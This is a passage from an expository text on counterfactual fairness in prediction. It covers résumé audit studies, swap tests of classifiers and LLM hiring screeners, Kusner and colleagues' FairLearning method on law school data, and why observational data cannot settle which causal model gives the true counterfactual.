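We can avoid much of this difficulty by asking a narrower question: what would the employer have done had the applicant seemed to be of another race, rather than what would have happened had the applicant been of another race? James Greiner and Donald Rubin gave this approach its best-known formal statement in 2011. As Kohler-Hausmann explains, it makes the decision-maker the subject of the experiment. The treatment is the race that the decision-maker perceives, which happens at a definite moment. The experimenter can treat everything in the applicant's life before that moment as background and hold it fixed.

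This makes the question testable, but the answer leaves out any effect that race had on the applicant before the encounter. Greiner and Rubin acknowledge that much depends on a willingness to "exonerate the decider from responsibility for prior events". The approach also requires care about what happens afterwards. In a case about traffic stops in Alamance County, North Carolina, an expert analysed 20,059 forms that sheriff's deputies had filled in, and the judge complained that the analysis did not account for factors such as drivers' behaviour towards the officer. But an officer who has already seen the driver may judge the same behaviour differently depending on the driver's ethnicity, so controlling for the officer's account could hide some of the effect of ethnicity.

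Researchers run such experiments with actors or on paper. Devah Pager sent matched pairs of college students to apply for jobs in Milwaukee with invented résumés that showed equivalent education and experience. Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman sent testers to car dealers, and had them wear similar clothes, drive similar rented cars and follow a bargaining script. Experiments on paper allow tighter control, since the experimenter can change the name and nothing else.

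The most famous paper experiment is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They answered about 1,300 newspaper advertisements for jobs in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés, and assigned names at random that employers would associate with White or with Black applicants. Résumés with White-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with Black-sounding names. Because the names were assigned at random, differences in qualifications cannot explain the gap.

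The experiment also varied the quality of the résumés. A better résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding names. This fits Kohler-Hausmann's argument that identical credentials mean different things to employers when the applicants seem to differ in race. An employer who knows that schools are segregated may read the same high-school diploma differently, and no choice of school on the résumé is neutral. She therefore denies that such studies measure the effect of race alone. She still accepts them as evidence of discrimination, because most people agree that applicants with these credentials deserve the same treatment whatever their race.

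Experimenters also cannot be certain what a name changes in an employer's mind. They control the signal but not what the employer perceives, and a name can suggest social class as well as race. In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*, the philosopher Naftali Weinberger defends well-designed experiments as tests for discrimination but rejects the standard accounts of what they manipulate, including the one based on perceived race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) observe that the predominant view in causal inference treats the effect of race as the effect of perceived race, and commonly treats that effect as what the law calls disparate treatment. If that view is right, these studies could establish or discredit a claim of discrimination in court.

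### Swapping words in the input of a program

A program is easier to test than an employer. Bertrand and Mullainathan could not show the same employer the same résumé twice under two names without arousing suspicion, so their results are averages across employers. An auditor can give a program two versions of one text and compare the outputs. If the outputs vary by chance, the auditor can run each version many times.

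Garg and colleagues introduced this test for text classifiers in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2019). Toxicity classifiers had rated "Some people are gay" as toxic but "Some people are straight" as harmless. The paper's measure, counterfactual token fairness, is how far the prediction moves when a word for one group is replaced with a word for another. Garg and colleagues tried replacing all the group words with the same neutral marker, adding swapped sentences to the training data, and penalising the classifier during training for scoring a sentence and its swapped version differently. The neutral marker and the penalty both reduced the differences in predictions without reducing accuracy.

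They also recognised that some sentences should not get the same score after a swap. "That's so gay" is an insult but "That's so straight" is not, because the words have different histories. Even in this simplest form of the test, someone has to judge which swaps leave the meaning unchanged, much as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would expect.

Later audits applied the method to large language models that assess job applicants. For *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned names. The models scored women higher than men with similar qualifications, but scored Black men lower than comparable White men. The researchers estimate that these differences could change the chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points for otherwise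 similar candidates near a hiring threshold.

Karvonen and Marks (2025) found larger differences, and the racial gap was in the opposite direction. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, they tested models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In simple tests, an instruction not to discriminate removed most of the bias. When they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points and favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

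The two audits do not contradict each other, because they used different models and prompts. But they show that a swap test's result on one prompt is weak evidence of its result on another. An auditor who used only Karvonen and Marks's simple prompts would have approved models that discriminated when the prompt resembled a real hiring task.

### What a swap leaves unchanged

A program could pass a swap test on every possible prompt and still not be counterfactually fair. A swap changes A but leaves X, the rest of the record, as it is, whereas counterfactual fairness also requires changing X in whatever ways the change in A would have caused. For example, a swap compares the group 1 applicant who scored 55 with a group 0 applicant who also scored 55, but under the original equation she would have scored 65 in group 0.

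| Forecast a pass for | Actual record (group 1, score 55) | After a swap (group 0, score 55) | Counterfactual (group 0, score 65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone with 60 or more | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 60 or more in group 0, 50 or more in group 1 | Pass | Fail | Pass |

Neither condition implies the other. The single pass mark satisfies the swap test for every applicant, because the rule doesn't use group, but it is counterfactually unfair to her. The two pass marks are counterfactually fair but fail the swap test. The two conditions agree when A doesn't affect the rest of the record.

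A program that works on a table of data can therefore pass a swap test just by satisfying fairness through unawareness. The car insurer that left race out of its formula would pass, even though its predictions depended on race.

The same distinction applies to the evidence about Harvard admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*. An expert for the plaintiffs described an Asian-American man with a 25% chance of admission. His chance would have been more than 36% if he had been treated as a White applicant, and more than 95% if he had been treated as an African-American applicant, "with all other characteristics unchanged". Kohler-Hausmann cites these figures to argue that a counterfactual difference is not enough to determine whether there was a wrong. The figures come from a swap, so they show that the university's decisions depended on race given the rest of the file. To determine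 whether the decisions were counterfactually fair, one would also need to know how the rest of each applicant's file would have differed had the applicant been of another race.

A swap is the right test if the auditor wants to know only whether an employer or a program reacts to signs of a person's group. The auditor still has to find all the signs. Karvonen and Marks found that language models could infer applicants' race from their colleges and became biased as a result. A test that changed only the name could miss this bias. The auditor could change the college too, but race may also have influenced the applicant's school, address, previous employers and grades, so the auditor would have to decide whether to change each of those as well.

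Kohler-Hausmann argues that an experimenter who wanted to remove every effect of race from a résumé would be trying to undo the consequences of a racial order for one applicant. The experimenter would need detailed historical and sociological knowledge of how race had shaped that person's opportunities. She offers this as a reason to doubt the whole exercise, but a designer who wants to meet the criterion first has to build a causal model that contains that knowledge.

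## Building a fair predictor from an assumed causal model

Given a causal model, a predictor is fair by Lemma 1 if it uses only the background variables U and features that A does not cause. The data don't include U, so in FairLearning, the procedure that Kusner and colleagues propose, the designer uses the model to infer U from each person's record and then trains an ordinary predictor on the result. The procedure does not check whether the causal model is correct.

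### The FairLearning algorithm

The inputs are a training set with A, X and Y for each person, and a causal model that includes a distribution for U. The designer also chooses a type of predictor, such as a logistic regression or a neural network, and a loss function, which measures how far predictions fall from the outcomes. There are four steps:

1. For each person in the training set, use the model to work out how probable each value of U is, given that person's A and X. This is the abduction step, and the result is the posterior distribution of U. Draw m values from it. If there is no convenient formula for the posterior, Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard simulation technique, can supply the draws.
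2. Replace each person's record with m copies, and attach one of the drawn values of U to each.
3. Fit the predictor to the enlarged dataset by minimising the loss. Its only inputs are U and the features that A does not cause.
4. For a new person, find the posterior of U from their A and X, compute the prediction for each possible U, and report the average.

In the first section, the college knew only that an applicant from group 1 had scored at least 50, so her U was equally likely to be 0 or 5. If the fitted predictor gives a 60% chance of passing at U = 0 and 70% at U = 5, the college reports the average, 65%.

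Kusner and colleagues use the outcome Y to fit the causal model and the predictor, but not to infer a person's U, because the college will not know Y when it makes a forecast. The fitted predictor does not take A as an input, but the college still needs A to infer U.

Averaging over U in the last step can make the prediction depend on A again. Suppose talent U is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the fitted predictor of an applicant's first-year mark is 50 + 20U. The entrance test reveals U in group 0, but everyone in group 1 gets the same score. A talented applicant from group 0 gets a prediction of 70. Had she been in group 1, her record would have contained no information about her talent, and the college would have averaged 50 and 70 to get 60. Each prediction from a known U is fair, but the average also depends on how much the record reveals about U, which can differ between groups.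 Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that the posterior of U typically depends on A, and answer that this is a difference between individuals. In this example, however, that dependence changes the prediction for the same applicant. The problem disappears if A and X together always determine U.

### Three levels of assumption

Kusner and colleagues describe three levels at which a designer can work, with stronger assumptions at each.

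At Level 1, the predictor uses only recorded features that A does not cause. The designer has to know which features these are, but doesn't need equations or U. But when A is race or sex, there may be few or no such features.

At Level 2, the designer uses expertise in the field to add background variables U with a definite meaning, such as knowledge. These influence the recorded features with some randomness, so a record makes some values of U more probable than others but does not determine U exactly. The predictor can now learn from features that A affects. The main risk is that U may not actually be independent of A.

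An unrecorded factor's name can also suggest more than the model supports. Kusner and colleagues fitted a Level 2 model to 38,609 records of men whom New York police stopped in 2014. In the model, race and an unrecorded factor labelled "Criminality" influence whether officers searched, frisked or arrested a man or used force. The factor is assumed to be independent of race, so within the model any prediction based only on it is counterfactually fair. But it stands for anything else about the men that the police responded to, criminal or not. Kusner and colleagues offer the model only as an illustration and do not claim that it has a solid theoretical basis.

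At Level 3, the model is deterministic. Each feature equals a function of its direct causes plus an error term, so the designer can subtract the function's value from the recorded feature and use the remainder as an input. This extracts the most information from the record but requires the strongest assumption, that the equation correctly describes how A affected each person's features.

### Predicting grades at law school

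Kusner and colleagues tried Levels 2 and 3 on a Law School Admission Council survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. The survey records each student's entrance exam score (LSAT), grade-point average before law school (GPA) and average grade in the first year of law school (FYA). The task is to predict FYA, and the protected attributes are race (R) and sex (S). Kusner and colleagues could not use Level 1 because they believe that race and sex bias all three scores.

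Their Level 2 model has one background variable, the student's knowledge K:

- K ~ Normal(0, 1)
- GPA ~ Normal(b₁ + k₁K + r₁R + s₁S, σ)
- LSAT ~ Poisson(exp(b₂ + k₂K + r₂R + s₂S))
- FYA ~ Normal(k₃K + r₃R + s₃S, 1)

The sign ~ means "has the distribution", and the Poisson is a distribution for whole numbers. The other lowercase letters are coefficients to estimate from the data. The researchers inferred K for each student and predicted FYA from K alone.

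The Level 3 model has no knowledge variable, only an error term for each score:

- GPA = b₁ + r₁R + s₁S + ε₁
- LSAT = b₂ + r₂R + s₂S + ε₂
- FYA = b₃ + r₃R + s₃S + ε₃

The error terms are independent of race and sex but may be correlated with one another. The researchers regressed GPA and LSAT on race and sex, took the residuals (actual minus predicted scores) as estimates of ε₁ and ε₂, and predicted FYA from these.

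They trained every predictor on 80% of the students and tested it on the rest. The table gives the root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical gap between predicted and actual grades.

| Predictor | Inputs | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Knowledge (Level 2) | K | 0.929 |
| Additive (Level 3) | Residuals of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 |

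The two fair predictors have errors about 6% and 5% higher than the full one. The additive predictor does slightly better than the knowledge predictor, in line with its stronger assumptions. The comparison leaves out one useful benchmark, the error from predicting the same grade for everybody. That would also be counterfactually fair, so the table does not show how much the fair predictors had learned. (Rosenblatt and Witter later reran the experiment to compare the criterion with demographic parity.)

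Kusner and colleagues then tested the full and unaware predictors for counterfactual fairness. They assumed the knowledge model was true, fitted its coefficients to the survey, and used it to generate artificial students, first with the observed race and sex and then with a different race or sex. The full predictor's grades shifted whenever race changed, and the unaware predictor's grades shifted less. Changing sex made little difference because the fitted coefficients for men and women were close (0.93 and 1.06 for GPA, and 1.1 for both on the LSAT).

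This test could not have exposed a wrong model, because the counterfactual students came from the model itself. Suppose students' knowledge when they apply depends on their race because of the schools they went to. In the model, knowledge would still be independent of race, so a predictor based on K would pass the test while being unfair to real students. The test also compared whole distributions of predicted grades, so it could miss changes that raised some students' predictions and lowered others'.

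Kusner and colleagues anticipated the complaint. They reply that researchers normally test causal methods on simulated data that satisfy the assumptions, to learn how the methods perform with limited samples, and that validating the causal model is a separate step with its own literature. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment as a test of an algorithm, but a law school that wanted to use the predictor would still have to validate the causal model.

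### One applicant in the additive model

The following coefficients are invented, and race is the only protected attribute, with two groups:

- GPA = 3.3 − 0.2R + ε₁
- LSAT = 155 − 8R + ε₂

An applicant from group 1 has a GPA of 3.4 and an LSAT score of 152. The equations give 3.1 and 147 as the averages for her group, so her residuals are ε₁ = 0.3 and ε₂ = 5. Let the fair prediction be 0.5ε₁ + 0.04ε₂, in standard deviations above the average first-year grade. An unaware predictor might apply the same weights to the scores themselves: 0.5(GPA − 3.3) + 0.04(LSAT − 155).

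| | Actual record (group 1) | Counterfactual record (group 0) |
|---|---|---|
| GPA | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| LSAT | 152 | 160 |
| Residuals | 0.3 and 5 | 0.3 and 5 |
| Prediction from residuals | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Prediction from scores | −0.07 | 0.35 |

The unaware predictor places her slightly below average, but would have placed her well above average if she had been in group 0. The fair predictor compares her with her own group and gives her 0.35 in either group.

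That result depends on everyone in group 1 losing exactly eight LSAT points. The regression and her residual would be the same if half of them lost sixteen points and the rest lost none. But if she lost sixteen, she would have scored 168 in group 0 and the prediction from her residuals would have been 0.67, so the additive predictor would be unfair to her.

### The smallest possible loss of accuracy

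A fair predictor cannot be more accurate than the best unrestricted one, where accuracy means closeness to the recorded outcome. In the law school case, the researchers think race and sex have biased that outcome, so part of the loss of accuracy is deliberate.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, worked out how large the loss has to be. They assume that U is independent of A, and that anyone who knows a person's group can compute U from X and X from U. Each person then has exactly one counterfactual record. Let f be the most accurate unrestricted predictor, and let x′ be the features the person would have had in the other group, a′. The most accurate counterfactually fair prediction is

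P(A = a) f(x, a) + P(A = a′) f(x′, a′).

It is an average of the predictions for the actual and the counterfactual record, weighted by the sizes of the two groups.

To see why, suppose that three quarters of the college's applicants with U = 5 are in group 0 and average 62 in their first-year exams, while the rest are in group 1 and average 54. An unrestricted predictor would predict 62 for those in group 0 and 54 for those in group 1. A fair predictor must give them all the same prediction, because each applicant would have had the same record as those in the other group if they had belonged to it. The single prediction with the smallest mean squared error is the overall average, 0.75 × 62 + 0.25 × 54 = 60. This is 2 marks from the group 0 average and 6 from the group 1 average, which adds 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 36 = 12 to the mean squared error for these applicants.

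Zhou and colleagues prove the general formula. For squared error, the unavoidable addition is

Var(A) × E[(E[Y | U, A = 1] − E[Y | U, A = 0])²],

which in the example is 0.1875 × 8² = 12. For yes-or-no outcomes, with the usual logarithmic loss, it is the conditional mutual information I(A; Y | U), the amount that a person's group would reveal about the outcome to someone who already knew U. No counterfactually fair predictor can avoid this cost under the stated assumptions. It is zero for the insurer with the red cars, because race reveals nothing about accidents once aggressiveness is known. For a given gap between the groups, it is largest when they are equal in size.

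The weighted average is also the mean outcome among people with the same U, or E[Y | U]. FairLearning estimates the same quantity if it uses squared error and the record determines U, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough predictor the two methods would make the same predictions. In simulations with the true counterfactuals, Zhou and colleagues found that their combination had a lower error than predicting from U alone or from the averaged features of Zuo and colleagues, and that all three were perfectly fair. The difference in error comes from learning with limited data, since the ideal predictor is the same.

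A designer can also combine predictions from an existing predictor without retraining it. If the counterfactual records are correct, the result is fair even when the original predictor is poor, because a person and their counterfactual self receive the same average of the two predictions. *CAFP* (2026) describes a simpler average that changes A but leaves X unchanged. Like a swap test, it addresses only the predictor's direct use of A.

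The loss of accuracy can also be divided among the causal paths from A to the outcome. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, trained predictors that remove A's average effect along some paths and keep it along others. On 2018 US census data about government employees' salaries, accuracy fell most when they removed the influence of sex that passes through family status, education and work. Removing the direct influence of sex narrowed the gap between men's and women's predicted salaries most per unit of extra error. They conclude that fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension.

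A counterfactually fair predictor can use more information than one that meets the stricter constraint that the protected attribute A have zero effect along every path. In a linear example, the predictor that meets the stricter constraint ignores a feature that A affects, including the part of it that A did not cause. An additive predictor would subtract A's contribution to the feature and keep the rest, so that A's direct effect on the prediction cancels its effect through the feature.

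### When the counterfactuals are wrong

Outside a simulation, the designer has to estimate the counterfactual record. Zhou and colleagues prove a bound on the effect of errors in that estimate. If the prediction changes by at most L for each unit of change in the features, and the estimated record is always within ε of the true one, then predictions in the actual and counterfactual worlds differ by at most Lε on average. If the college's prediction rises by at most half a mark per test point, and its counterfactual scores are always within four points of the true ones, the average unfairness is at most two marks. In the example with group averages of 62 and 54 (assuming the same gap at every U), the squared error could rise by up to 6.75 beyond the unavoidable 12. The college could use the bound to compare scenarios, but it could not calculate its own ε without knowing the true counterfactuals.

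A second problem is that a predictor learns from real records, so it may predict poorly for badly estimated counterfactual records, which may look unlike any real one. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding each person's estimated counterfactual record to the training data, paired with the person's actual outcome. The counterfactual outcome might well have been different, but a fair predictor has to give both records the same prediction anyway.

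They tested this on artificial law students generated by a neural network trained on the survey, with sex as the protected attribute. The researchers therefore knew each student's true counterfactual but could hide it from the methods. The combined predictor with the extra training data was fairer and more accurate than predicting from U or from averaged features. In simpler simulations with random errors in the counterfactuals, the combination without extra training data also did best. When the error was a small constant shift, the other two methods were fairer, though less accurate. A wrong causal equation can cause this kind of error by shifting a whole group's counterfactuals in the same direction. Zhou and colleagues call estimating counterfactuals an unavoidable challenge for the field and note that it also makes proposed methods hard to validate.

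### Allowing luck to differ between the two worlds

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that each person has a single counterfactual record. It works at Level 2, where students with the same ability and group can still have different records because of luck, such as a noisy neighbour during homework. The paper assumes that ability can be computed from A and X. Its counterfactual keeps a student's ability, changes the group, and redraws the luck. The paper proves that, in this setting, counterfactual fairness means demographic parity among people of equal ability.

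They also derive the most accurate predictor that satisfies this condition. It finds the percentile of a student's unrestricted prediction among students of the same group and ability, then averages the predictions at that percentile across the groups, weighted by each group's share of students. Suppose a student in group 1 has an unrestricted prediction of 62, which is at the 80th percentile, and the 80th percentile for equally able students in group 0 is 70. If three quarters of students are in group 0, the fair prediction is 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 62 = 68.

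The ranking can be more accurate than predicting from ability alone because it also uses other information in the record. On the law school data, with ability inferred by Kusner and colleagues' Level 2 method, its error was 5.4% higher than an unrestricted predictor's, compared with 8.6% higher for predicting from ability alone. Unfairness, measured as the squared distance between the groups' distributions of predictions at equal ability, fell to about 1% of its original level.

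The gain comes from a weaker criterion. Generali Lince and colleagues also ran a comparison in which each student had one exact counterfactual. The comparison used the background variables that Zhou and colleagues' method extracts. The table shows the average change in predictions between a student's actual and counterfactual records.

| Predictor | Error | Average change in prediction |
|---|---|---|
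| Unrestricted | 1.032 | 0.136 |
| Generali Lince and colleagues | 1.038 | 0.148 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 1.057 | 0.000 |
| Background variables only | 1.095 | 0.000 |

By this measure, the new predictor was no fairer than the unrestricted one. The comparison is not well suited to this predictor, because the extracted variables form tight clusters, which violates one of the comparison's assumptions. But the result is consistent with the definition, because a particular student's prediction may differ between the two worlds if luck may differ.

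A designer who finds that full fairness sacrifices too much accuracy can mix the fair and unrestricted predictions. Generali Lince and colleagues prove that an equal mix of the two ideal predictors has a quarter of the unrestricted predictor's unfairness and a quarter of the fair predictor's extra squared error. They measure unfairness as a squared distance, so the distance itself is only halved. With limited data, their upper bound on unfairness is roughly inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of records, so halving the bound takes about eight times as many records.

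These guarantees assume that the inferred ability is free of A's influence. In simulations, Generali Lince and colleagues mixed some of a biased feature into the ability variable. As they added more, unfairness rose and then levelled off, while prediction error fell. A designer who chooses between causal models by predictive accuracy could therefore choose one that fails to separate ability from group.

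## Why data cannot reveal the true counterfactual

The methods in the previous section all start from a causal model that someone has to supply. Counterfactual fairness depends on what would have happened to each person if they had belonged to another group. Two models can give different answers to that question even if they predict the same result for every possible observation and experiment, so a college can't rely on its records or on experiments to identify the right model.

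### Two models with the same data

Suppose a lottery assigns each person to group 0 or group 1, and U is the result of a fair coin toss, recorded as 0 or 1. Each person has one feature, X, which is also 0 or 1. In model 1, X = U in both groups. In model 2, X = U in group 0 but X = 1 − U in group 1.

| U | Model 1, group 0 | Model 1, group 1 | Model 2, group 0 | Model 2, group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
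| 0 | X = 0 | X = 0 | X = 0 | X = 1 |
| 1 | X = 1 | X = 1 | X = 1 | X = 0 |

Changing a person's group has no effect on their feature in model 1 but reverses it in model 2. In both models, half the people in each group have X = 1, so each of the four combinations of A and X makes up a quarter of the records. If an experimenter put everyone in either group, half of them would have X = 1 under both models. Setting X directly would not change A in either model. Therefore, no observation of A and X or experiment on them can distinguish the two models.

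The prediction Ŷ = X is counterfactually fair in model 1, because everyone would have received the same prediction in the other group. In model 2 it is unfair to everyone, because each person would have received the opposite prediction. A predictor that uses X in group 0 and 1 − X in group 1 is fair in model 2 but unfair to everyone in model 1.

A predictor that is fair in both models must give all four kinds of record the same prediction, which makes it useless. Fairness in model 1 requires the same prediction for people in different groups with the same X, and fairness in model 2 requires it for people in different groups with different X. The records would also look the same if 30% of people followed model 2 and the rest followed model 1, or with any other split, so Ŷ = X could be unfair to any share of the population from none to all.

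The ambiguity remains even when the effects of group do not cancel out exactly. In model 2 they do, so the averages do not show them. One might prefer model 1 because it is simpler and because researchers often assume that such exact cancellation does not happen (an assumption called faithfulness). Suppose instead that 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 have X = 1, so that group clearly has an effect. Both columns below fit these figures.

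| What a person's X would be | Few people affected | Everyone affected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in either group | 40% | 0% |
| 1 in group 0 only | 20% | 60% |
| 1 in group 1 only | 0% | 40% |
| 0 in either group | 40% | 0% |

The prediction Ŷ = X depends on group for 20% of people in the first case and for everyone in the second. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) notes that experiments cannot determine how a person's outcomes under two treatments are related unless the researcher adds an assumption. One such assumption, monotonicity, would select the first column. Here it means that nobody would have X = 1 in group 1 but X = 0 in group 0. An experiment could refute this by finding more people with X = 1 in group 1 than in group 0, but could not confirm it.

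*A Review of Causal Inference* (Liu, 2008) explains that scientists can sometimes get around the impossibility of rerunning an experiment on the same subject. They can apply two treatments to the same object in turn if timing makes no difference and the first treatment has no lasting effect, or apply one treatment to each of two objects if the objects are alike in every relevant way. An engineer can make both assumptions about espresso machines, but neither is plausible for a life spent as a member of a racial group.

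### The correlation between two scores

Test scores raise the same problem in a less extreme form. Let X(0) be the score a person would get in group 0 and X(1) the score they would get in group 1. Silva assumes that both are normally distributed and that group membership is as good as random. The records of group 0 then give the mean and variance of X(0), and the records of group 1 give those of X(1). The records give no information about ρ, the correlation between the two scores, because each person's record contains only one of them.

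With means of 0 and variances of 1, a person from group 0 who scored x would have had a score in group 1 drawn from a normal distribution with mean ρx and variance 1 − ρ². (Silva's note prints the means as 1, but the formula is the one for means of 0.) For a person who scored 1, this gives:

| ρ | Score in the other group | Chance that it would be below 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | N(0, 1) | 50% |
| 0.5 | N(0.5, 0.75) | 28% |
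| 1 | exactly 1 | 0% |

A predictor equal to the score is counterfactually fair if ρ is 1. If ρ is 0, a person's actual score does not help predict what they would have scored in the other group, and the same predictor is badly unfair. If ρ is −1, the score in the other group would be −1, which is the counterpart of model 2. The predictions have the same distribution in both groups whatever ρ is, so demographic parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness.

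The admissions equation, X = 60 − 10A + U, implicitly sets ρ to 1, because everyone scores exactly ten points lower in group 1 than they would in group 0. Suppose that U has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10 in both groups, but that a person's value of U in one group has a correlation of only 0.5 with their value in the other. The records would not change. But the applicant from group 1 who scored 55 would no longer have a definite counterfactual score of 65. Her score in group 0 would average 62.5, with a standard deviation of about 8.7. The rule with pass marks of 60 and 50, which was fair under the original equation, predicts a pass for her in group 1, but would have predicted a pass in group 0 with a probability of only about 61%.

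Silva warns that even experts can misread an equation such as X = A + ε as shorthand for "the score depends on group and on other things". The equation means that ε would have been the same number for a given person whatever the value of A. Writing ε with a subscript A, so that each value of A has its own error, produces a different model that no experiment can distinguish from the first. The choice between the two models can decide whether a predictor is fair.

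Park, Yang and Icard want modellers to state this choice openly. In *Counterfactual spaces* (2026), they observe that structural causal models make the two worlds share as much as possible by definition. They propose describing both worlds with a single joint probability distribution, in which the modeller specifies how much information the worlds share, from none (independence, ρ = 0 in the table above) to everything (synchronisation, ρ = 1). The framework can represent every value in between, but the modeller still has no data from which to choose one.

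### Unfalsifiable equations

When Kusner and colleagues introduced counterfactual fairness, they wrote that structural equations are "in general unfalsifiable even if interventional data for all variables is ...", because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same distributions. Researchers can test some parts of a model against data. Once a model has passed those tests, Kusner and colleagues regard the rest of it as conjecture, to be revised if, for example, someone measures a previously hidden variable and the new data contradict the model.

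Such measurements would help in the coin example, because an analyst with records of U could compare it with X among members of group 1 and see which model was right. In practice, recorded variables rarely determine a test score completely, and whatever they leave unexplained has an unknown correlation of its own. In *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014), the statistician Philip Dawid calls the U in such models "a somewhat imaginary quantity" and observes that if U had to be observable, the models would apply only where recorded variables fully determine the outcome.

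A doctor running a drug trial can measure patients before they take the drug and be confident that the drug did not affect those measurements. But nobody can measure an applicant's talent before her race or birth sex is settled, so even a perfect measurement would not show whether her talent would have been the same had she belonged to another group.

### Dawid's objection

In an earlier paper, *Causal Inference Without Counterfactuals* (2000), Dawid argued that statisticians should avoid such assumptions wherever they can. As Liu explains, the argument rests on what Dawid calls Jeffreys's law, the principle that two models should lead to the same conclusions if no observation could distinguish them. For example, three researchers might agree about how patients respond on average to each of two treatments, and about how much the responses vary. One thinks the variation comes entirely from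 lasting differences between patients, which would affect the response to either treatment equally. The second thinks none of it does, and the third thinks half of it does. No data could settle their disagreement, yet they would give different answers about how much a particular patient gained from one treatment rather than the other.

Dawid also objected to what he called fatalism, the idea that a patient's response to each treatment is fixed before any experiment reveals it. If chance affects the course of a person's life, there may be no fact about what the applicant would have scored in group 0.

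Dawid proposes instead that we ask only what we need to know to act. In the 2014 paper, he considers whether to take aspirin for a headache. He needs two probability distributions for how long the headache will last, one if he takes the aspirin and one if he doesn't. He then chooses the option with the smaller expected loss. A randomised trial can estimate both distributions, and the choice doesn't depend on the correlation between a person's two possible responses.

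Pearl replied in 2000 that scientists should insist on testable questions but may use whatever theories they find convenient to answer them. This is a good defence of counterfactuals as an intermediate step, since the untestable part of a theory often does not affect the answer. It does not work for counterfactual fairness, because the criterion is defined by the untestable quantity itself. Other critics compared Dawid's position to logical positivism, which philosophers had long abandoned. Dawid asked them to judge his arguments on their merits rather than by whether they were fashionable.

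But Dawid's method cannot replace counterfactual fairness either. He distinguishes the effects of causes ("will aspirin cure my headache?") from the causes of effects ("was it the aspirin that cured it?"). Questions of the second kind arise in court when someone has to assign responsibility, and Dawid accepts that they appear to require some form of counterfactual reasoning. Counterfactual fairness also concerns the causes of effects, because it depends on whether a person's group made a difference to her prediction, given her known record. Someone persuaded by Dawid has to abandon that question or accept a range of answers. Dawid suggests narrowing the range by collecting more information about each person, and bounds or a sensitivity analysis can show how much the answer still depends on assumptions.

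### Which counterfactuals an experiment can sample

An experimenter could physically draw samples from some counterfactual distributions, so Dawid's claim in 2000 that one can never observe counterfactuals "by definition" is too sweeping. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, call such distributions realizable. A distribution is identifiable, by contrast, if one can calculate it from other data and stated assumptions.

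The argument starts from the premise that a person can go through each causal mechanism only once. A patient who has taken a drug can take an antidote and try again without the drug, but may have developed a tolerance, so the second trial is in effect on a different patient. However, an experimenter can sometimes give different values of the same variable to different mechanisms.

Raghavan and Bareinboim imagine a college that uses one program to screen applicants' CVs for admission and another to screen them for a scholarship. The college wants to know whether applicants who passed the admission screening but were refused a scholarship would still have been refused if the scholarship program had taken them to be of another race. The experimenter can send the same CV to both programs under different names. Each program runs once, and the pair of results is a sample from a counterfactual distribution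 that the causal graph and ordinary experiments do not determine.

In simulations of this example, programs trained to meet fairness measures based on ordinary experiments still had a disparity of more than five percentage points on the counterfactual measure in nearly half of 1,000 runs. Programs trained on the sampled counterfactuals nearly always met the requirement.

The experiment relies on the assumption that the name is the only sign of race, and it keeps the rest of the CV the same. Like the swap tests described earlier, it changes the information a program receives about the applicant but not the applicant's life.

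The paper's general rule is that, when an experimenter can separately control what every mechanism receives, a counterfactual distribution is realizable if and only if sampling it does not require observing the same variable under two different conditions. The joint distribution of a person's outcomes under two treatments is therefore never realizable. The distribution in counterfactual fairness is also not realizable whenever A affects X and the predictor uses X, because the criterion conditions on the person's actual features and also involves the prediction from the features she would have had instead. To sample it, the college would need the same applicant to grow up twice, with a different value of A each time, and take the entrance test both times.

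*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* applies realizability to the choice of experiments and asks researchers to state which interventions they can carry out. No set of feasible interventions would be enough to determine whether a prediction based on a person's whole life record is fair.

### Ignorability

In the examples so far, group membership has been random, so the records at least showed how scores would be distributed if everyone belonged to one group. When membership is not random, the records may not show even this distribution.

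Ignorability is the assumption that the features people would have under each value of A are statistically independent of the value of A they actually have. In symbols, X(a) is independent of A for every a. Randomised trials satisfy this assumption because they assign treatment by chance. In a drug trial, the patients who did not get the drug therefore show how the others would have fared without it. For the college, the assumption means that the actual scores of applicants from group 0 show how applicants from group 1 would have scored had they been in group 0.

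The assumption fails in the first section's example, where weaker students from group 1 tended not to apply. To see how this affects one applicant's counterfactual, suppose that X = 60 − 10A + U still holds, that U is 5 or −5 with equal probability in both groups, and that people who score below 50 do not apply to the college.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| U = −5 | Scores 55, applies | Scores 45, does not apply |
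| U = 5 | Scores 65, applies | Scores 55, applies |

Every applicant from group 1 has U = 5, but only half of those from group 0 do. The average score is 60 in group 0 and 55 in group 1, so an analyst who assumes ignorability will estimate that being in group 1 lowers a score by five points instead of ten.

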